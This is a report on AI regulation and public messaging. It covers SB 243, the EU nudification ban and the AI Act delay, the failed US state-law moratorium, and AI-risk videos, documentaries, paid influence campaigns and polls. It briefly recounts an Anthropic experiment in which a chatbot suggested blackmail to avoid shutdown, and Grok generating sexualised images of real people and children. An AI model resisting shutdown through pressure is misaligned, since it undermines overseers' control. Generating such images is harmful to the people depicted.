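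The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, and repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for these users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

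The law is weaker than Garcia's claim after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. It requires a protocol but sets no standard for how well it must work and doesn't require outside testing. The extra protections for minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, but the law doesn't require operators to check. It also doesn't cover customer service bots, most video game characters or simple voice assistants.

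The deaths created enough pressure to enact a law, but not the stricter bill that reached the governor's desk at the same time and would have cost companies more. Assembly Bill 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Child advocates had argued that this bill protected children better, according to CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could amount to a complete ban for minors.

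### Grok's pictures and the European ban

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of X, started a trend by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini made by Grok, the chatbot built into X. Users soon discovered that Grok would edit photographs of other people in the same way. They typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and the results appeared publicly on X. The same platform therefore generated the images and spread them through its ranked feed.

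The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days and used AI to sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The estimate for children rests on so few images that chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for the software's mistakes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the researchers did not look at the prompts, so they couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented people, a caveat missing from nearly every headline that gave the 3 million figure.

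Several countries blocked Grok. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and five days later restricted edits that undress real people. In March, members of the European Parliament proposed an EU-wide ban on tools that make such edits and added it to a package of changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that was already going through Parliament. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the agreement reached in May directly to the outrage over Grok.

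*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) goes further than the American law because it covers AI systems as well as images. It bans selling or supplying an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Deliberately using a system to make such material is also illegal.

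But the ban covers only images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity. The regulation expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do neither. The ban therefore does not help a woman whose colleagues put her in a bikini on X, even though pictures of that kind began the scandal. The drafters had reasons for this limit, since a wider rule might have caught swimwear advertising and clothes shops' virtual fitting rooms.

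The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' apps but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU that afternoon. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who had been targeted with deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One afternoon is too short to test the law, but many of these sites have little presence in Europe, which makes them hard to fine. The Commission has started with companies it can reach, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

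### The same law delayed the rules on high-risk AI

The regulation that banned nudification tools also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, essential services, policing and border control. Companies that sell these systems will have to manage risks such as bias, inaccuracy and poor security. The regulation delayed these duties by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

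The dates suggest that the outcry over Grok did not crowd out other AI rules, even though Europe banned the harm with shocking pictures and postponed the rules on harms without any. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, six weeks before Musk posted his bikini picture. Its proposal would have let the duties start earlier if technical standards were ready, but set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the national governments made those dates fixed. The outcry therefore added a ban to the package without extending the delay beyond the limits the Commission had already proposed.

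The official reason for the delay was that the standards telling companies how to comply were late, and many countries had not set up authorities to supervise them. This reason was also unrelated to deepfakes. Business lobbying mattered too. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the package through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Her colleague Michael McNamara spoke instead about legal certainty and said he was proud of the ban.

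The ban and the delay were separate decisions, but passing them together had consequences. The package had to become law before 2 August, when the old duties would have started, and the EU's official journal published it nine days before then. Because of that deadline, the ban became law about six months after the scandal, much faster than most European legislation. The ban may also have made the delay easier to vote for. Members who wanted the ban but disliked the delay had a single vote on both, which might explain some of the 174 abstentions, though nobody has shown that this changed the result. Combining the two also changed the publicity. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced simpler rules for business and protection for citizens in the same headline, without mentioning there that job applicants would wait another sixteen months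 for that protection.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In the United States, concern for children and musicians helped save a much wider range of AI laws. On 22 May 2025, three days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz, who had written the Take It Down Act, led the effort to pass this moratorium in the Senate. He evidently saw no contradiction between punishing people who post deepfakes and placing as few rules as possible on AI companies.

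Cruz first tied the moratorium to $42 billion in federal broadband money, so states would have to choose between the grants and their AI laws. When the Senate's rules official objected, he tied it to a new $500 million fund instead. He then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. StateScoop describes a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and spared some laws, including those protecting children online and people's likenesses.

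Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June. She said the provision could let large technology firms "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the moratorium altogether, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1, early on 1 July.

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once the deal had collapsed, a frustrated Cruz himself urged the Senate to drop it, so many of the 99 had been prepared to accept some version a day earlier. Concern for children was also only one of several reasons for opposing it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, written from Cantwell's side, lists objections from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys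 general, who had their own powers to defend, and emphasizes the broadband money.

Still, Blackburn's change of mind ended the compromise, and she explained it in terms of particular people. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025), she cites sexual images of children and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Music is a major employer in Nashville, and the record industry's trade association had campaigned against the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the vote the right thing "for kids, for families, and for our future" in its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025).

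Neither senator's account mentions extinction or loss of control. Yet the moratorium would also have blocked the state laws on frontier AI that followed, so people worried about catastrophe benefited from a campaign to protect singers and schoolchildren. This is the clearest case of concern about immediate harms helping efforts to regulate catastrophic AI risk.

### A drama about accounting software

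Britain had recently seen how much difference a few named victims could make, in a scandal that involved no AI. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that could show money missing when none was. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches, for crimes such as theft and false accounting. Many had been told that nobody else was having trouble with the system.

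The facts were public long before most people knew them. *Computer Weekly* reported the problem in 2009. In 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and a public inquiry followed. By the end of 2023 the courts had overturned fewer than a hundred of the convictions, through individual appeals.

On 1 January 2024 the television channel ITV began showing *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about Alan Bates, the victims' organiser, and several of his colleagues. On 10 January Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a law to clear everyone still convicted. It took effect on 24 May and quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own version.

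This is better evidence for the power of drama than anything in the American cases of 1979 to 1998. In the month before the law was announced, the facts had hardly changed and no new accident had happened, but millions of people had just watched the drama. In Kingdon's terms, though, the problem and the policy were already in place when it aired, and only the politics was missing. In December, an official advisory board had recommended overturning all the convictions, and the government owned the Post Office and had already agreed to pay compensation.

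The 2024 Act did little for future victims of faulty software, because it left in place the presumption in courts in England and Wales that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. That presumption had made it very hard for the postmasters to defend themselves. The Act also left out people convicted because of Capture, an older Post Office system that the drama did not cover.

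### Why some harms mobilise people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which AI dangers move people to act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This format makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call them all important.

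Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which performed most consistently. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, coming last or second to last in most groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. Since these weapons could also cause a catastrophe, people may be less put off by the scale of a disaster than by being unable to picture how it would happen.

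Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak response to the risk of extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot but has no experience to compare with machines taking over. Trippenbach and colleagues took all three explanations from other fields and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on AI. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 with the news of Raine's death. Google reports searches relative to their peak, so "near zero" means low compared with that August.

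The study's origins call for some caution. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a policy institute, the Centre for Future Generations. They consider extinction a real danger, so they didn't want it to come last. But they were looking for a strategy, and an earlier report by the foundation had drawn attention to jobs and relationships. The test also measured which message people found more compelling, not whether anyone signed a petition, and a theme that comes last of six can still persuade a lot of people.

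Psychologists explain the power of a named victim more simply, by saying that people respond more strongly to one identifiable person than to statistics. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to help one hungry girl, shown with her name and photograph, as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But a 2023 repeat with about a thousand people found no such difference. Trippenbach and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the effect. Their worst-performing mental health message was a short first-person story about an AI therapist, which did badly enough to pull down the average for the whole theme.

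A named victim may matter more for what she can do than for the sympathy she attracts. She can sue, and she or her mother can testify, give interviews and sit in the gallery while politicians vote. Garcia did most of these things for at least a year. Nobody can yet do them on behalf of people who might die in an AI catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will later help against catastrophic ones. A scandal about chatbots might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also be useful for frontier AI. They also warn that campaigns could stop at shallow measures such as age limits. The results so far are closer to the warning. The Take It Down Act contains none of the three measures. California's law adds some liability but requires neither audits nor tests. The European ban comes closest, because a company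 must build in safeguards before it releases a system that could foreseeably make the banned images. However, those safeguards need to cover only two kinds of image.

### Many victims, little law

Public concern alone did not determine which laws came first. Jobs were the strongest theme in the message test, yet legislators have passed very little on the subject. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared about losing work to AI but seldom saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Protecting jobs would also cost far more than the measures in the new laws. A large company can cheaply delete a picture within 48 hours or show a reminder every three hours, while protecting millions of jobs would mean taxes, subsidies or limits on automation. Downs expected enthusiasm to fade when people learned the price of a solution, but the three new laws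 required almost no sacrifice from the voters who supported them.

Fraud has far more victims than nudification. Americans reported losing more than $12 billion to fraud in 2024, though nobody knows how much of that involved AI. Fraud has led to fewer new AI laws, partly because it was already a crime. In January 2024, a fake recording of President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote. Within a few weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered cloned voices. Counting only new statutes therefore exaggerates how much legislators neglect harms that older statutes already cover.

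That excuse works less well for biased decisions. Discrimination in hiring and lending was also illegal before AI, but a person whom software rejects for a job rarely learns that software was involved, let alone that it rejected others like her more often. Ranked feeds have little to spread without an event or a picture. Colorado passed a broad law against discriminatory AI decisions in 2024 but postponed it in August 2025. The duties Europe has delayed include its main protections against biased AI.

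Bias also divides the American parties, unlike child safety. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override them. ZwillGen (2025) names rules on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency as likely targets, and notes that the order treats laws against algorithmic discrimination as forcing AI to alter "truthful outputs". The proposed override exempts child safety laws. Stanford CIS (2025) notes that a draft leaked a month earlier lacked this exemption.

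Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that by June 2026 the White House was offering to support federal laws on children's online safety, age checks and digital copies of people's voices and faces if Congress agreed to override state AI laws. Blackburn had said that much the same protections must come before any override. In 2025, concern for children and artists had prevented Congress from overriding state AI laws of every kind. The administration was now offering to address that concern separately, which would leave state laws on bias and frontier AI without their most popular source of support.

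## 2025 and 2026: AI danger on YouTube and TikTok

Most of the AI videos that people watched on YouTube and TikTok in 2026 were about memes, job-hunting tips and new ways to make pictures, not danger. Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction paid for videos, a few of which reached millions of viewers. Groups backed by the AI industry paid to spread different messages.

### What 25,000 videos were about

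Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, led the broadest analysis so far, Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*. His team searched YouTube and TikTok for keywords linked to positive or negative views of AI and collected about 25,000 videos from 2026, with more than 2 billion total views. Software transcribed the speech, and two language models removed irrelevant videos, classified the rest as embracing or resisting AI, and assigned each a topic. The team checked samples by hand to set the models' confidence threshold. It weighted topics by views, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

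Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that views split in the same ratio, with a quarter going to videos that resisted AI.

| Topic | Share of its own side | Implied share of everything |
|---|---|---|
| *Embracing AI* | | |
| Memes and visual effects | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | 19% |
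| Creative tools | 15% | 11% |
| Learning | 8% | 6% |
| AI companions | 4% | 3% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | 0.8% |
| *Resisting AI* | | |
| Creative theft | 22% | 5.5% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | 4.8% |
| Lost jobs | 13% | 3.3% |
| General dislike of AI | 13% | 3.3% |
| Existential risk | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% | 1.5% |

On these figures, existential risk accounts for about 2 per cent of the 2 billion views, or some 40 million. People watched more videos about AI companions than about existential risk. If the three-to-one ratio applies only to the number of videos, and resisting videos drew half of all views, existential risk's share would be 4 per cent. Its 8 per cent share within resisting videos is close to its share of the news articles on AI's harms and risks that Allaham and colleagues sorted.

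Even the 2 per cent includes some videos that are not about machines taking over. One of Hall's examples warns of Anthropic's Mythos model falling into the wrong hands, which is a fear about what people might do with it, and another calls AI demonic. Many of the most popular videos were clips of Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known figures giving their opinions. Famous experts seem to have started the alarm on Twitter in 2014, and they were still the source of much of it.

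The biggest complaint was that AI steals from artists. Hall found signs of an organised movement on TikTok, with its own hashtags, joint requests to take down AI content, and a custom of paying fellow artists for work. Creators who complained about lost jobs often named a culprit, such as Mark Zuckerberg. People in the creative movement also police each other. In August 2026, viewers of Hank Green, a popular science presenter, heard him use a phrase typical of chatbots and suspected that AI had written his script. Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) describes the reaction as ugly.

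Readers of Hall's article raised two good objections to the three-to-one ratio. The first was that people may watch a clip without endorsing AI. A clip with 2 million views counts as embracing AI even if its comments are full of complaints about "AI slop", and creators may post such clips mainly because they are cheap to make. Hall had partly allowed for this by calling the two groups "adopters" and "resisters", after deciding that "positive" and "negative" were too strong.

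The other objection was to counting memes, because someone who uses AI to make a video of a dancing panda has expressed no opinion about AI. Without memes and effects, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one, and existential risk rises to about 3 per cent of what remains.

The choice of keywords is harder to correct for. A search for praise and complaints misses neutral explainers, and a longer list of complaints would probably have found more resisters. View counts also give a ten-second clip the same weight as a half-hour film, so existential risk may take up a larger share of viewing time than of views. The average is a poor guide to what any one person sees, because ranked feeds quickly adjust to what each user spends time on. The two per cent figure suggests that the subject was small, but it is too unreliable to treat as a measurement.

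A larger study by the sociologist Tina Law may settle some of this. She is assembling more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025 and plans to analyse both the videos and viewers' comments, according to UC Davis. Her early work has found that AI companies such as Google make some of the explainer videos. Viewers who want to know whether AI needs regulating may therefore be learning about it from companies that would be regulated.

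### Two films by a careers charity

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice with a focus on large-scale risks, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first long film dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which companies use AI to speed up AI research and, in one of two endings, the AI kills everyone. The makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but the film had 8.9 million by December 2025.

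The second film was about something that had really happened. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* film | "MechaHitler" film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The makers' figure of $0.39 is slightly below the $0.42 calculated from the rounded totals. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, report that the first film had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million by March 2026.

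Trippenbach and colleagues had found messages about extinction the least compelling of the six kinds they tested, yet the film about extinction drew far more views than the one about a real scandal. Two films are far too few to overturn a survey, and the extinction film also had three more months to collect views, the novelty of a new channel and a mention in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. Survey respondents were also choosing which of four short messages made the most striking argument, while people on YouTube were choosing what to watch next. Stories about the end of the world are a familiar kind of entertainment, so the same person could enjoy the film and still care more about jobs.

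Viewers of each film watched a little over nine minutes on average, about a third of its length. So most of the first film's audience probably never reached the emotional ending that its makers thought helped it succeed. Critics also complained that the film did too little to tell viewers how much the scenario depended on its authors' guesses.

The makers thought that testing different titles and thumbnails was crucial, while an endorsement seemed to matter less. Green, one of YouTube's best-liked presenters, urged his followers to watch the second film twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone, but the makers saw no clear rise in views afterwards. YouTube's ranking evidently did more than his endorsement to bring in viewers.

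### What an hour of viewing is worth

A dollar spent on the first film bought about 525 minutes of viewing, and a dollar spent on the second bought about 144. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch (2025) calculated that a dollar would buy only about eight minutes of viewing through YouTube advertising or a Super Bowl commercial. Paying people the world's average hourly income to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar.

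Abramovitch wanted to compare AI safety channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Minutes alone would treat every viewer and every message as equally valuable, so he multiplied them by three further numbers:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence. Fidelity measures how important the message is and how well it gets across, relative to a minute of video by Robert Miles, a long-established presenter on AI safety. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Good channels produced between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, or 20 to 40 cents per adjusted hour.

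The weights can easily affect the result more than all the other inputs. Abramovitch expected the audience weight to fall between 0.1 and 100 and fidelity between 0.01 and 10, so together they could change a result by a factor of a million. The underlying data were also unreliable. One creator replied that the estimate had understated his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs by a factor of three. With his own figures, his score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, arguing that unpaid work should count, but accepted that some of his data were wrong.

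He also suggested that an audience of only the American president might deserve a weight of up to a billion. Reagan's screening of *WarGames* makes such a large weight more plausible, because it influenced policy but would add almost nothing to total watch time.

80,000 Hours was nearly as uncertain about the value of its films. It guessed that an hour spent watching a video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. By that measure, the first film cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. It had little information about who was watching and didn't know whether anyone acted differently afterwards. Charities that campaign against factory farming have made documentaries for much longer, and they also lack clear evidence that the films are a cost-effective way to help animals.

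Watch time also does not show whether viewers were already convinced or would otherwise have watched another video about AI risk. The channel's third film, released in March 2026, was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and included an interview with Bill Foster, a serving congressman. Messinger and Floyd said they had tried harder this time to tell viewers what to do next, with a web page offering more background, ways to gain skills and a list of opportunities. These steps are reasonable for a careers charity, but none of them puts direct pressure on a legislator.

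### Paying creators who already have an audience

Other groups decided it was easier to reach people through established creators than to build their own audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and early 2026. One YouTube video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Green's science show that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), which also describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their posts during the programme to AI's effects on society.

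The Future of Life Institute funded 30 video and other digital projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. It also bought conventional advertising. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, reported an $8 million campaign in February 2026 to win support for regulating AI. That sum would have paid for 50 films at the price of the *AI 2027* film, though they would not all have been hits.

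Creators do not necessarily share the fears of the sponsors who pay them. Green told the *Inquirer* that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted to show his viewers a range of opinions. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, mostly makes TikTok videos about AI and work, for an audience that is about 70 per cent women. Sponsors therefore pay for attention to their subject, but creators still decide which dangers their audiences hear about. In the 1988 framework, each creator is another amplification station, and each has followers to keep happy.

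Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, drew a much larger audience to one of his videos by changing a word in its title. The video was about an experiment in which a chatbot made by Anthropic suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views, a quarter of the views that Hall's figures imply for existential risk in 2026.

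Anthropic's researchers had supplied the material, and Spartz chose the part that frightened people most. The video may have taken off late for other reasons, and 80,000 Hours found that lurid words in its own titles didn't reliably help. But a creator who has seen a failed video apparently take off because of the word "murder" has good reason to look for it in the next paper. Spartz has since moved from news about AI companies to stories about how superhuman AI might take over.

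The spread of these videos also drew criticism of the campaigners. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of the technology. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of people who predict disaster. An online account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One crime is not evidence of what millions of other viewers took from such material, but it gave opponents of regulation an argument that did not depend on whether the warnings were true.

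### Documentaries in cinemas

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In the film, co-director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and asks leading researchers and company heads what kind of world his child will live in. He hears first from people who expect disaster and then from optimists. The Center for Humane Technology promoted the film heavily, and its co-founder Tristan Harris appears in it.

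*The AI Doc* earned $1,271,825 in American cinemas, about half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is a small audience of little more than 100,000 people. If they all stayed to the end, they watched for about 180,000 hours in total, an eighth of the time people spent watching the *AI 2027* film on YouTube. By April, people had watched the trailer for *The AI Doc* 5.8 million times.

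In September the film reached Netflix, and the Center for Humane Technology told supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. Few seem to have watched it right away. Netflix (2026) did not list it among the ten most-watched English-language films for 14 to 20 September, when *Shrek* came tenth with 2.2 million views. It also missed the following week's list, when the tenth film had 2.5 million. But both lists count views worldwide, and the film may not have been available everywhere. It had also been on sale and on another streaming service for months, so the people most eager to see it may already have done so.

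Harris has been open about the purpose of frightening people. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said that companies and countries race because each fears losing to a rival, and that the race will change once they are more afraid of everybody losing together. His theory concerns the people who run companies and governments, and his organisation hopes cinema audiences will influence them through public pressure. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign page, *The AI Doc*, offers viewers a discussion guide, a list of seven principles with suggested laws, and a movement to join.

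Emily Bender, the linguist who calls the danger of extinction a fantasy, gave an interview for the film and regretted it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) called the film hype that flattered both believers in doom and believers in progress. They preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, shown at the same festival, which traces AI's history and the interest some of Silicon Valley's founders took in eugenics. A third documentary, Nick Holt's ironically titled *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, reached the Tribeca festival in June. Weitzman (2026) found it enlightening and anxiety-provoking.

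### Messages paid for by the industry

The industry's allies had more money to spend. Build American AI, an advocacy group that does not have to name its donors, grew out of Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group's main aim was to have Congress regulate AI instead of the states. By August 2026 the group had about $50 million, enough to make about 300 films at the cost of the *AI 2027* film. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group would spend millions defending data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

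Some of the industry's message came from people who did not appear to be advertising. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to recommend articles about AI. The investigation, published in November 2026 by a group critical of AI companies, followed the links in their posts. The links passed through a tracking address, which recorded the creator and the campaign, before opening the article. The address seems to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. The firm declined to comment.

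Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the posts had no indication of payment, although one was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Only three of the articles were cautious about AI. The evidence that someone paid for the posts is strong but circumstantial, and the evidence about who paid is weaker. Most of the activity was on X, with some on YouTube and other sites, so the findings offer little evidence about TikTok.

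The most common themes of these campaigns were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the administration was right about selling chips to China. Other articles attacked "doomers". The campaigns did not try very hard to persuade people that AI is harmless. Telling conservatives that the wrong people are building AI may redirect their suspicion more than it reassures them. It could also make them trust Anthropic and OpenAI less on everything, including safety.

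Campaign advertisements paid for with AI money often did not mention AI. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their executives gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November elections, though the donors included both OpenAI and Anthropic, which disagree about regulation. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Neither would have given viewers a reason to think about AI, let alone worry less about it. The spending was more likely to influence the candidates, who knew where the money came from.

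### Whether viewers change their minds or write to legislators

No published experiment seems to have tested whether watching one of these popular films leads people to contact a legislator. The nearest evidence is about beliefs, and most of it comes from asking people the same questions before and after they see something.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a book talk on extinction risk at Harvard University. The median estimate of the risk from unrestrained development of advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and 96 per cent of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least beforehand changed their views most. But the audience was not typical of the public, since they had chosen to attend a talk on extinction and their median estimate was already 50 per cent when they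 arrived. Unlike people watching a feed, they also heard a live speaker and a conversation that presented both sides.

News items have changed people's views less. In tests described in *AI X-risk in the News*, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by about 8 percentage points after people watched a Fox News video and by about 4 after they read a Fox News article. As *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* explains, such tests ask everyone the same questions before and after they see the material. Participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and without a comparison group, the tests can't show how much answers change just because people are asked twice. Like the surveys taken on the night *The Day After* aired, they also don't show whether the change lasts.

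Fewer studies have tested support for regulation. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study of 100 people in which short explanations raised both concern about AI and support for regulating it. Wilson wanted a mass movement for AI safety, and the sample was small, so the result is mainly a reason to run a larger trial. AI experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers gave them articles on AI safety, and their concern rose only slightly, by too little to rule out chance.

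*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a better-designed experiment registered in June 2026, is under way but has not yet reported results. It randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions, then measures their support for regulating AI. Its other questions are mostly about jobs, income and taxes, so it may reveal more about economic fears than about fear of extinction.

Campaigners have only totals for letters to legislators. ControlAI reports more than 150 million views of its material, 140,000 signatures on an open statement and 50,000 messages sent to lawmakers with its online tools. That is one message for every 3,000 views, but the rate among people who watched a video could be higher or lower. Some senders may have come from a newsletter or a friend, some may have written several times, and others may have written without using the tools. ControlAI could measure the rate by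 giving each video its own tracked link, as Urban Legend seems to do for the articles it promotes.

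## 2024 to 2026: public worry and laws on the most advanced AI

Opinion polls cover the wider public as well as the unusual minority who write to legislators about AI. By the autumn of 2026, polls showed that large majorities of Americans were uneasy about AI and favoured stricter rules, but that few of these people ranked AI among their top political priorities.

### What Americans told pollsters

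In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Pollsters who worded the question differently got much lower figures. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll that asked how high people thought the risk of extinction was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June that asked whether extinction was likely, and YouGov asked about technology in general.

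| What the pollster asked about | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI threatening human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| A technology ending the human race (YouGov) | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
| Human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News) | High risk | 33% |
| Humanity going extinct because of AI (Jain) | Likely | 27% |

These answers are consistent, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. But a campaigner can truthfully quote 73 per cent and a sceptic 27 per cent for the same country in the same year.

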